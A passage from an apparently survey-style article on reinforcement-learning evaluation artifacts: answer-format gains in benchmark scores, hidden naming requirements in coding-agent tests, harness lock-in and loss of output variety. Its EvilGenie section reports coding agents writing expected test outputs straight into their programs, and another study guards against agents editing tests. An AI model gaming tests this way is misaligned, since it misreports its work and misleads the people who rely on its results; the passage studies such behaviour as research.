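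Re-scoring also can't show that a strict grader caused the shift to boxed answers. Boxes were already by far the most common answer format in mathematics before training, so ordinary drift would favor them too. The releases include no model trained with a permissive grader for comparison.

### Prompts, extractors and models that change the result

The 82% depends heavily on extractors that look in the box first. For the two that look only there, the format share was 85% and 83%. For the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also searches the text, it was 56%, though this figure rests on only nine comparisons. The project's evaluation script searches for an option letter when its main function doesn't return one. Without that fallback, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor's format share is 84%.

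The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In an earlier pilot, Lyu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on MMLU, replacing the default system message with a request for a boxed letter. The reported gain was 18.0 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 12.4, so the format share was 31%. With the main study's two prompts, the format shares for the same models and benchmark were 88% and 86%.

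In the pilot, the fixed extractor could read an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's. Those readable answers were about equally accurate, at 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained model. If both had been 55.8% accurate, the trained model's score would still have risen by 11.7 of the 12.4 points. Users would probably welcome a model that states an answer more often, so it makes sense not to count this gain as format, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning either.

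The clearest exception is a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, trained with the DAPO algorithm. Before generating the model's outputs, Lyu said that a format share below 40% would restrict the main result to models of 7B and below. The share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the base models of the four smaller pairs. This left training little room to increase box use, and the reported and fixed-extractor gains were close, at 6.4 and 5.8 points.

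When the prompt didn't ask for a box, the gains measured by the two extractors also nearly matched, but partly by coincidence. The base model boxed 1.1% of its outputs and the trained model 14.8%, so the MATH extractor missed most answers from both. Its gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came from the trained model's few boxed answers, while the fixed extractor's gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points came from most of the outputs. The 2.1% format share gets 86% of its weight from this prompt, so the low boxing rate is better evidence that this model didn't pick up the boxing habit strongly.

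The 32B pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and developer, so its size may not explain its different result. A training grader that looked for answers somewhere other than a box would have much the same effect. The smaller pairs all come from one family of releases, and the three built on Qwen models account for 98.5% of the reported gain. A 24B Mistral pair had only three usable comparisons, too few to estimate its share reliably.

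Re-scoring can also fail outright. In a pilot on a Llama-3.1-8B pair with 100 questions, training moved answers away from the places that the fixed extractor checks. The trained model scored 19 points lower than the base model with that extractor, the same with the MATH extractor, and 5 points higher with Open-Reasoner-Zero's. Where the fixed extractor did find answers, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model. Lyu's main study excludes such comparisons because the fixed extractor finds answers at very different rates for the two models.

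### Disputes over the starting score

Lyu's percentages describe outputs generated for the study and don't break down any developer's published score, but a comparison with published scores is still useful. The table gives the MMLU accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor. The rows from Lyu's outputs use the prompt that asks for a boxed answer.

| Source of the score | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
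|---|---|---|---|
| Published by SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

The three sources report nearly the same score for the trained model, but their scores for the base model differ by up to 30 points. Most of the disagreement about how much training helped therefore comes from the base model's score. But the published evaluation used a different prompt and more random sampling, so its low base score may have causes other than missed answers.

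Chandak and colleagues had raised this problem in 2025. They compared the starting scores in seven widely discussed reinforcement learning papers with official results from the Qwen developers or with standardized evaluations. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline. They name answer format and parsing as possible causes, along with sampling temperature, response length limits and the lack of worked examples in the prompt.

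One of the seven is the *Spurious Rewards* study, which rewarded a model for boxing any answer. It reported a starting score of about 49% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while a standardized evaluation gives 64.3%. That difference is larger than the 13.8-point gain the study attributes to the format reward. But a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score, perhaps by as much, in which case the gain would remain. Settling the question requires running both models through the same evaluation, which requires developers to release the trained model or its outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask for both.

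The 64.3% comes from Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, who evaluated many released models with a single answer extractor that can parse mathematical notation. They recommend such an extractor to avoid false gains from formatting. On MATH-500, SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 76.9%, 12.6 points above the base model. Lyu studied the same pair of models. The trained model seems to have improved at mathematics, but most of its apparent improvement on MMLU came from changing where it wrote the answer.

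Mathematics scores can also include a large format gain. When Chang and colleagues trained SmolLM2 with `####`, its strict score rose by 31.3 points, of which 26.2 were format gain. The Qwen base models in Lyu's study already boxed nearly all their math answers, so training could add little format gain.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-examined gains that disappeared for reasons unrelated to format. The Open-RS family of models was reported to improve by 10 to 15 points over a starting model that had already learned from long written solutions, but they found no statistically significant improvement in their standardized evaluation. Some of the benchmarks are very small. The 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Results also varied by several points between random seeds.

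Using the same extractor for every model doesn't guarantee a fair starting score either. In the same evaluation, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 57.5%. Lyu found that this base model almost never stops writing before it reaches the length limit, so the 3.3% may be a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

### Teaching the format first

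Another way to separate format from ability is to teach the starting model the format and then see how much of the gap remains. *MiMo* (2025) describes a version of this test on Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. It reports that in the first steps of reinforcement learning, the base model mainly learned to adapt to the answer extractor, for instance by boxing its mathematical answers. The developers therefore gave another copy a small amount of training on written examples, meant to teach the format, before reinforcement learning began. That copy started with a higher score, but after 500 steps it scored lower than the copy without this training.

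The later gains therefore involved more than format, though the initial training may also have made the model less able to explore. The published scores are consistent with a mixture of format and other gains. Reinforcement learning raised the base model from 37.4% to 93.6% on MATH-500 and from 32.9% to 56.4% on AIME 2024, a much harder test. Models that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured at 30% to 35% on AIME 2024 scored 76% to 88% on MATH-500. A base model that scores 32.9% on AIME can probably solve far more than 37.4% of MATH-500, so part of the MATH-500 rise is likely due to format. The AIME rise is harder to attribute to format.

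Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, adapted every model to the test before scoring it, including those that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They first trained each model on one question with a known answer, to teach it the format. They then trained it on the test questions themselves without using the answer key, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often across 32 attempts.

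In the original developers' published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel adapted all the models, the gap nearly vanished. The change was largest for a 3B Llama model, whose base version rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500 while its fine-tuned version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, cutting the lead from 49 points to 6. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept their advantage.

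The 0.6% clearly doesn't measure mathematical ability. But the procedure changes the base model's weights by putting it through its own reinforcement learning before the comparison. Training on unlabeled questions added more to a 1.5B model's MATH-500 score than the single labeled question did, so the adaptation probably teaches more than format. Wang and Heckel also found nearly the same accuracy on questions held out of the adaptation, which makes memorization of the test unlikely. Their results show that brief extra training can close most of the gap. Lyu's method doesn't change the weights, so it measures format more cleanly, but it can't detect skills that a base model would show only after adaptation.

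No one appears to have made this measurement on a frontier model released in 2026. The largest model in Lyu's study has 32 billion parameters. Re-scoring needs outputs from the model as it was just before reinforcement learning, and developers of the leading closed models generally don't release that version. Open releases often don't qualify either. Lyu rejected twelve candidates, almost all because their developers had started reinforcement learning from an already fine-tuned model.

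Developers report scores in a way that could allow the same effect in other models. Lyu examined 18 recent releases of reasoning models and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the training domain, at least 13 of which were scored by extracting answers from generated text. If frontier base models follow format requests as reliably as the 32B model does, the format gain is probably small when the prompt states the format, but it could still be large when the prompt doesn't.

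## Coding agents and hidden tests: guessing another programmer's choices

Hidden tests for coding agents often require a detail specific to one task, such as a function's name. Agents sometimes pass these tests anyway. They may have learned the test author's habits, but there are other possible explanations.

### A name that appears only in the tests

One task in SWE-bench Pro comes from Ansible, a tool for configuring many computers at once. The task is to write code that detects a machine's locale, meaning its language and text-encoding settings. Ansible's programmers solved it with a function called `get_best_parsable_locale` in a new file, and the hidden tests import that function from that file. Because the function is new, the repository doesn't contain its name. As in the pylint task, an agent that chose another name would fail at the import, even if its code picked the right locale.

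*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026), which uses this example, credits Jatin Ganhotra with identifying such "hidden naming contracts" in April 2026. The tests in these cases require a name from the reference solution that is in neither the bug report nor the original repository.

*RealSWE* (2026) explains that each SWE-bench Pro task has a problem statement, a list of requirements and an interface field, which gives details such as function signatures so that fewer correct solutions fail. An agent that receives all three parts doesn't have to guess the Ansible name, but it would have to if the benchmark or training set supplied only the bug report, as the original SWE-bench does. OpenAI found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Pro despite the interface field.

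A model can have trouble recognizing that a test is unfair when it requires unstated wording, as with the deprecation warning described earlier. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives another case from Django, where the hidden test checks the full text of a warning about the `length_is` template filter. Human annotators judged the test unfair, but a language model judged it adequate until it received guidance drawn from earlier annotations.

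Sometimes the hidden requirement lies outside the tests. Some graders run without a network connection and keep a local store of the library versions that the reference solution needs. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, rebuilt such a store from the tools of Lego-RL, a system for training coding agents. They tried it on tasks whose reference solution changes a library version. With this store, 6 of 15 solutions that the benchmark's official grader had accepted failed, and all six passed once they had their own libraries. On one task, three models had each added a version of a library that the reference solution doesn't use. Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because they expected problems, so 6 in 15 is not a general rate. When they only switched off the network, none of the 59 accepted solutions that this could have affected failed.

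### How often names cross between code and tests

To find hidden names automatically, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* introduces a method called DefUse. It compares the code and the tests before and after the original fix and lists the names that are new. It then keeps only those that one side defines and the other side uses:

$$\big(\text{def}(\Delta c) \cap \text{use}(\Delta t)\big) \cup \big(\text{def}(\Delta t) \cap \text{use}(\Delta c)\big)$$

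Here $\Delta c$ is the new code and $\Delta t$ the new tests. `get_best_parsable_locale` qualifies because the new code defines it and the new tests call it. A helper function that only the new code uses doesn't qualify, since an agent can rename or omit it without affecting any test.

DefUse found crossing names in 66 of 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with an average of 2.4 names in each of those 66. It also found them in 44 of 142 tasks from FEA-Bench, a collection of feature requests, and in 29 of 40 Java tasks from Multi-SWE-bench.

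The figure of one half applies only to the 131 Python tasks in which two other methods had already found new names, not to SWE-bench Pro as a whole. That selection left out most tasks that add no names. A later experiment in the same study used all 68 tasks where DefUse found something. If those came from the benchmark's full set of 266 Python tasks, the share is about a quarter.

DefUse also does not read the task description, so it counts names that the description states. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated how hard each of 160 crossing names would be to recover without the reference solution. On its scale, 0 means that the task description states the name, 1 that the repository contains it, 2 that convention narrows it down, and 3 that the original programmer chose it freely. The average rating was 1.88, so a competent programmer could probably work out a fair number of these names,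 and fewer are hidden than DefUse counts.

A failed import alone doesn't show that a test was unfair, because the missing name may have been in the agent's instructions. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, agents failed the tests for new behavior in 1,304 stages. In 228 of these, the agent's work kept the test suite from compiling. Mismatched interfaces, including missing names and wrong types, caused 61.4% of the 228. But 44.1% of the missing names appeared in the current stage's specification and another 30.5% in an earlier one, so about three quarters were available to an agent that read and remembered its instructions.

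### What changes when agents get the names

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* gave three models different amounts of information about the crossing names in the 68 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Information about the crossing names | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 2.9 | 55.9 |
| Names only | 22.1 | 10.3 | 54.4 |
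| Names, types, file locations and signatures | 29.4 | 14.7 | 73.5 |
| The same, plus a one-sentence description | 16.2 | 16.2 | 66.2 |
| The same, plus a paragraph on behavior | 27.9 | 23.5 | 57.4 |

One hint gives names, locations and signatures, which for the Ansible task are the function's name, its file and its arguments. All three models scored 12 to 19 points higher with this hint than with no hint, so the tests fail some solutions that would pass if the agent knew what to call things and where to put them.

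Luna's results are the most informative. It solved 38 of the 68 tasks without a hint and 37 with only the names as a hint. If the tests had depended on arbitrary names that Luna couldn't know, it should have solved almost none without a hint. Either many of the names weren't really hidden or Luna had some way of finding them.

These comparisons are noisy, because each model attempted each task once per condition. Luna solved 11 fewer tasks with signatures, a description and a paragraph than with signatures alone, although the extra text should not have hurt. With signatures alone, it had solved only 12 more than with no hint. DeepSeek's results vary even more. In a separate experiment, it scored 72.1% with names, signatures and both kinds of description, compared with 27.9% for nominally the same information in the last row of the table. The two hints differed in layout and, according to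 the study, should not be compared. Still, if layout or chance can move the score by 44 points, one can't attribute a 19-point gain to the names with much confidence.

The effect was smaller or absent on the other benchmarks, except in Java, where DeepSeek solved 5 of 29 tasks without a hint and 10 when given the names.

### Why longer hints give away the solution

A benchmark could avoid all false failures by describing the reference solution in full, but it would then measure little more than whether an agent can follow directions. The longest hint for the Ansible task, thirteen times as long as the hint with the signature, specifies the shell command to run, the locales to prefer and the error to raise. A programmer solving the task would normally make these decisions, and some of them don't affect the test results.

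The same study varied how many names the hint contained. On the 131 tasks, DefUse revealed 1.2 names per task on average, while the broadest method revealed 17.2. DeepSeek solved 17 tasks with the short list and 29 with the long one, MiniMax 20 and 29, and Luna 91 and 95. If DefUse finds every name the tests depend on, the extra names can't prevent any false failures, so any gain from them must come from showing the agent how the original programmer organized the work.

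That reasoning has a gap, because DefUse checks only program names. It would miss details such as the wording of the `length_is` warning, which a longer hint might supply. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions after seeing the reference solution. They resemble the fields that people wrote for SWE-bench Pro, but don't show how much those fields reveal.

Even a function signature alone reveals some of the design. An agent given `get_best_parsable_locale(module, preferences=None)` can infer that it should write one function that chooses from a list of preferences. Luna, acting as judge, rated names and signatures at zero for how much of the solution they disclose, which seems too low for this one.

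### Four ways to pass a test with a hidden name

An agent that passes such a test may have inferred the name from the repository, remembered it from the real project, seen the tests, or learned through training what test authors tend to choose. Only the last is an effect that training with a strict grader might have, and a pass rate alone can't distinguish it from the others.

**Reading the repository.** An agent can use a project's existing conventions to guess the developers' choices. If every function that fetches a setting starts with `get_`, then `get_` is a good guess for the next one. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) studied the reverse problem, in which agents write tests and have to match the developers' unstated expectations. In 120 of the 200 tests that fell short because the requirement left something out, the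 agent had the missing information in its own files but failed to use it. For most of the other 80, the project convention appeared only in the developers' tests, which the benchmark had removed, so the agent had no way to find it.

Researchers can measure how much a coding agent follows the repository's conventions by changing the surrounding code and checking whether the agent changes with it, for example by switching from `get_` to `fetch_` when the repository does.

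Ansible is public, so a model may have read the finished function during its initial training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), models asked to name the file that needed fixing from a bug report did better on SWE-bench's own repositories than on outside ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorization. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected newer tasks and found that the best agent solved 22.96% of those from SWE-bench's repositories and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally simpler. This gap of about four points is weak evidence of memorization.

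A little more exposure to the projects used in an evaluation may not matter much. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training agents on the evaluation's repositories did not inflate their gains. If models have memorized these projects, they probably did so during earlier training on far more text.

Renaming helps here too. If a researcher changed the hidden tests to import `find_best_parsable_locale`, an equally natural name, an agent that was recalling Ansible would keep writing `get_best_parsable_locale` and start to fail.

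*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) had agents solve hard programming-contest problems in a folder that contained most of the test cases. Nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected valid outputs or contradicted the problem. In one of them, any positive first number is valid for an input of 1 if the second number is 1, but the stored answer has 20250126. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the expected outputs directly into its program on 4 of these nine problems, compared with 0.7% of the other 145. Claude Code did so on 3 of the nine and 2.1% of the rest, and Google's Gemini CLI on 2 of the nine and none of the rest.

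The models date from 2025 and nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large. An agent that can see an arbitrary requirement may copy the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Hiding the tests easily rules out this explanation, provided the agent can't download the original fix either.

To detect whether a model has learned the test author's habits, a researcher has to rule out the other three routes. They could write new projects after the model's training data ends, give them no consistent naming style, and keep the tests hidden. The same model would attempt these projects before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained version matched one author's names more often, and a copy trained on another author's tests matched that author's names instead, the graders would be the likely cause. None of the studies in this section does this. Luna's 56% without hints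 could come from any mixture of repository clues, memory, learned habits and names stated in the task.

### Training on strict tests that the agent can read

In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) built SWE-Playground, a single pipeline of language models that creates the projects, tasks and tests for a training set. A model proposes a software project and divides it into tasks, and an agent sets up the files with empty functions. Another agent then writes the tests, with instructions to be as strict as possible and not to anticipate how anyone will implement the feature.

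Zhu and colleagues argue that strict tests keep faulty code from passing. But they found that the tests tolerated no deviation, so passing them unseen would have been exceptionally hard for the agent writing the solutions. They let the agent read the tests, though it first had to work from the task description and write its own checks. After it finished, the system restored the original tests in case the agent had edited them.

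This in effect admits that the tests required more than the tasks conveyed, much as SpecGuardBench found for checks written by other models. An agent that is shown the tests no longer has to guess, but its solutions still reflect the test author's choices. It adjusts its code until the code fits the tests, and a model trained on the result learns from code that already follows those choices.

Zhu and colleagues used imitation, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 704 recorded attempts, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.8% to 17.0%. A version trained on 3,300 attempts from R2E-Gym, which takes its tasks from real projects, reached 19.0%. On SWT-Bench, where agents write tests that reproduce a bug, the SWE-Playground model improved from 0.72% to 4.48%, while the R2E-Gym model didn't improve. Learning from one pipeline's strict tests evidently didn't stop the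 model from passing tests that other people wrote. Zhu and colleagues measured only success rates, so it is unknown whether the model also picked up the pipeline's naming or structure.

### Training on hidden tests with the interface stated

The best evidence against the worry about graders comes from Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for the company Surge AI. In 1,000 of these, the agent changes a real repository and hidden tests grade the result. In the other 700, the agent works in a command-line environment to produce something, such as a working configuration, and a hidden program inspects what it produced.

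The reward is the fraction of the requested checks that pass, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behavior fails:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{all existing-behavior tests pass}] \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{requested checks}}$$

An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing scores 0.25. Training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, with eight attempts per task, no KL penalty, and about one pass through the tasks.

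Mehta and colleagues then compared the original and trained models on six outside benchmarks. The trained model was trained with a simple harness in the style of mini-swe-agent, so the Terminus 2 and Claude Code harnesses were new to it. A harness is the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
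| SWE-bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Half of the intervals include zero, and SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, when the two overlapping Terminal-Bench versions are counted once. If the model had mainly learned the preferences of Surge AI's experts, we would expect little improvement on tests by other authors.

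Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts to see what had changed. One task was to add default values for function arguments to a programming language. The specification required them to work in both unnamed functions, `func(a = 1)`, and named ones, `func f(a = 1)`. The original model supported and tested only the unnamed form. The trained model began with the named example from the specification and then tried several variants. Mehta and colleagues attribute the change to the hidden grader, since an agent that can't see the tests does best by checking everything requested in the task. If they are right, a hidden test can push a model toward the stated requirement instead of the test author's private choices.

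That depends on the requirement being stated. The specifications in this training set list exact interfaces, output formats and edge cases, so an agent rarely has to guess a name. In a second example, the specification required a component with methods called `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The original model wrote both functions but placed them outside the component, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model put them inside the component, as specified, and passed all 137. The model learned to follow an instruction here, but if the specification had left the location open, it would have learned the author's preference from the same reward.

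Partial credit wouldn't have prevented this. Suppose four of eight attempts had placed the functions outside the component and passed 121 of 137 tests, scoring about 0.88, while the other four scored 1. Like GRPO, GSPO standardizes rewards within a group, so the advantages would be −1 and +1, the same as for rewards of 0 and 1. When attempts differ only in a convention, scoring by the fraction of tests passed penalizes the unconventional ones as much as all-or-nothing scoring does.

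The study by Mehta and colleagues makes it unlikely that training against one company's hidden tests teaches mostly that company's conventions, at least when the tasks are as explicit as these. They had no second training run with vaguer tasks or a different grader, so they can't tell whether vaguer tasks would have the same result. They also work for the company that built the tasks. The pairs they read come from tasks that only the trained model solved, so they would not have seen examples of harmful habits.

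### Models trained in one tool format

Learned conventions can be seen more directly in how agents use harnesses, because each harness requires its own command format. One may require a file edit as JSON and another as a shell command. An agent that finds the right fix for a bug but writes the command in the wrong format fails to apply the fix.

*Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, calls the resulting dependence "harness lock-in". It reports that a model from the Scale-SWE project, trained in a single harness, produced invalid output in all the others, so its success rate there couldn't be measured. Orchard's own model was trained with several harnesses, teacher models and task sources. It did better, but its score still dropped substantially in Kimi-CLI, a harness not used in its training.

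*Orchard* blames the narrow training, but the models it compares differ in more than the number of harnesses. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) isolates the variable better, by increasing the number of templates for tool commands in the training data while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of templates. The report concludes that variety keeps a model from memorizing one output structure.

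*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes testing one model in eight harness configurations from six families, with the same tasks and settings each time. Its developers report that performance carried over well between harnesses, and they credit the varied tools and formats in their training data. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not train a comparison model on fewer formats.

Mehta and colleagues' model is an exception, because they used one harness for its reinforcement learning and it still improved in two others. They started with a large, finished coding agent that could presumably already use many formats, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. Training on a single format may do less harm at that stage than when a model is first learning to act as an agent.

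None of these studies varies the number of people or models that wrote the graders, and it isn't clear that anyone has done so. The Qwen result is the nearest substitute. It fits the theoretical argument that a mixture of authors leaves a model less attached to any one habit, but a harness, unlike a hidden test, normally tells the model which command format to use. A direct experiment would train models on the same tasks, with tests written by one author in one version and by many in the other, and then compare the names and structures the models choose in new projects.

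## Loss of variety after reinforcement learning and its link to mode collapse

A model can settle on one form even when its grader accepts several, so a narrow grader explains only the narrowing beyond what would happen with a grader that accepts several forms. To measure that baseline, researchers need to know which forms the model could write before reinforcement learning and where they came from. Developers rarely publish enough about their pretraining data for researchers to find this out. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models.

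### Three solution formats and a reward for the answer

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents mixed with worked solutions. The solutions came from three public datasets, and a program can recognize each dataset's format. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions, all named `simple_math_problem()`. OpenMathInstruct1 solutions have Python code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are prose with a boxed answer. Zhao and colleagues varied how many times each dataset appeared in pretraining. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the school word problems that Chang and colleagues also used. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

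This reward was fair to all three formats only if the grader could read them equally well. For their tests, Zhao and colleagues ran the code in the two code formats and used Math-Verify to compare every final answer with the answer key. They don't describe the training grader separately. But it must have been able to read all three formats, because each came to dominate at least one run, and a format that earned no reward could hardly have done that. The grader may still have misread one format more often than another.

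The 150M model that had seen all three datasets was writing almost only TinyGSM-style code by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training questions). Its accuracy also rose fastest during that epoch. By the end of training, the share of test problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly, but its most frequent answer was right about 5% more often.

Variety also fell within the winning format. One model was pretrained only on TinyGSM, so it had no other format to abandon. It first used a mixture of single and double quotation marks around the docstring, a note at the top of a Python function, but settled on one kind during reinforcement learning. Python treats the two kinds alike, so running the code gives a grader no basis for favoring either. Someone who saw only the trained model might easily have mistaken this choice for a habit of the grader's author.

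### Which format won

In most of the 150M runs, the format that came to dominate was the one in which the model was most accurate before reinforcement learning. The exceptions show that neither accuracy nor frequency reliably predicts which format will dominate.

| Solutions in pretraining | Model size | Winner | Most common at the start? | Most accurate at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 four times | 150M | TinyGSM | No | Yes |
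| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | 150M | OpenMathInstruct1 | Yes | No |
| All three datasets | 1B | Prose | No | No |

In the first of these runs, the model started with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but the TinyGSM format became dominant within an epoch. In the second, the starting shares were similar, but the less accurate format became dominant and the model ended up worse at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a failure of reinforcement learning.

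The first run makes the rise of an uncommon format weaker evidence of a strict grader than the theory seemed to imply. If all formats earn equal rewards, drift under a fair grader should favor the most common one, so the rise of an uncommon one would suggest a strict grader. But if a model makes fewer mistakes in one format, a grader that accepts every format will still reward that one more often, and it can become dominant from a minority share even if the grader's author did nothing to favor it.

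Even a small difference in accuracy can decide which format dominates. If the policy uses each format at the same rate on every problem, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of one format over another by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues normally set $\beta$ to 0.001, so a gap of one percentage point multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At 0.01, the same gap multiplies them by only 2.7. When they raised $\beta$ to 0.01 in a PPO run, TinyGSM still became the dominant format, but some prose solutions remained. First-attempt accuracy was about the same as before, and the share of problems solved within 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001.

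After the same pretraining on all three datasets, the 150M model converged on the TinyGSM format during reinforcement learning, while the 1B model converged on prose. The 1B model had initially used prose least often and was most accurate with TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. If so, the format with the most room to improve may beat the one that starts out ahead, and a developer couldn't identify it from the starting model's scores.

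GRPO also converged on one format, but less steadily than PPO. In one run, the model was moving toward prose and then switched to TinyGSM while its accuracy briefly collapsed. A higher KL penalty preserved the other formats under PPO but not under GRPO.

Expert iteration produced only a mild preference. In this method, the model writes 64 solutions per problem, a program discards the wrong ones and the duplicates, and the original model learns to imitate the rest. Each round starts again from the original model, and Zhao and colleagues think this slows the shift. Removing duplicates may also help, because a solution the model wrote thirty times then counts only once. The criterion for a correct answer was the same as in PPO, so this is fairly direct evidence that the training method affects how much variety survives. However, expert iteration also left the models less accurate, and PPO might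 have kept more variety if it had been stopped at that accuracy.

### Training that keeps two strategies

A model doesn't always converge on one approach. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two methods for puzzles in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. In one kind of puzzle, the model applies a series of steps to a given number, and in the other, it finds the starting number from the result.

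Suppose adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, modulo 11. The forward method follows the steps in order, which gives $x + 4 \equiv 3$, so $x = 10$. The backward method undoes the steps, so $3 - 1 = 2$ and $2 - 3 = -1$, which is 10 modulo 11. Both methods work whether or not the starting number is given, but the model makes far fewer mistakes with the forward method when it is given and with the backward method when it isn't.

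The model first learned to imitate 2,048 solutions, each using one of the two methods at random. It then trained with GRPO on longer puzzles, with a reward for the final answer only. In all three runs, its accuracy rose to at least 95% on both kinds of puzzle, mainly because it learned which method suited which kind. Models that had learned only one method improved only on the puzzles suited to it and never discovered the other method.

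These results don't necessarily conflict with *Echo Chamber*. Each method was better for one kind of puzzle, while a single format may have been good enough for nearly all the school problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also used a KL penalty of 0.05, fifty times the usual value in *Echo Chamber*. And variety did shrink for any given puzzle, because a model that used to pick a method at random now nearly always used the one that suited the puzzle.

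The effect of the task mix can therefore look like a preference in the grader. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave 90% of the training puzzles a known starting number, about 90% of the model's solutions used the forward method. Someone who compared only the totals before and after training would see forward solutions rise from about half to about 90% and might suspect mode collapse or a biased grader. Counting the methods separately for each kind of puzzle would avoid this mistake.

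### New strategies under a length limit

Reinforcement learning can also introduce forms that a model rarely wrote before. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a small model that learns to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing `ae` with `c` and `bc` with `a`. Pretraining shows it only one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it has to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it earns a reward if the steps have the right layout and the last letter is correct. The grader doesn't check whether each step follows the rules.

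The trained model began to combine steps. With the two rules above, `bae` becomes `bc` and then `a`, but the model learned to go directly from `bae` to `a`. Combined steps started to become more common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single-rule steps by about update 12,500. Later, the model also learned to apply separate rules to different parts of a string at once.

The combined steps let the model solve problems that the starting model almost never solved. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After training, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits.

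The length limit strongly favored the new form, though. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and on the harder problems a solution that applied one rule at a time didn't fit. The limit worked much like a strict grader, denying reward to a valid way of solving the problem. The experiment shows that a model can find a new form when the old one stops earning reward, but not that reinforcement learning adds variety when both forms earn it.

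### Pass@k and the limits of a trained model

Most of the debate about lost variety relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

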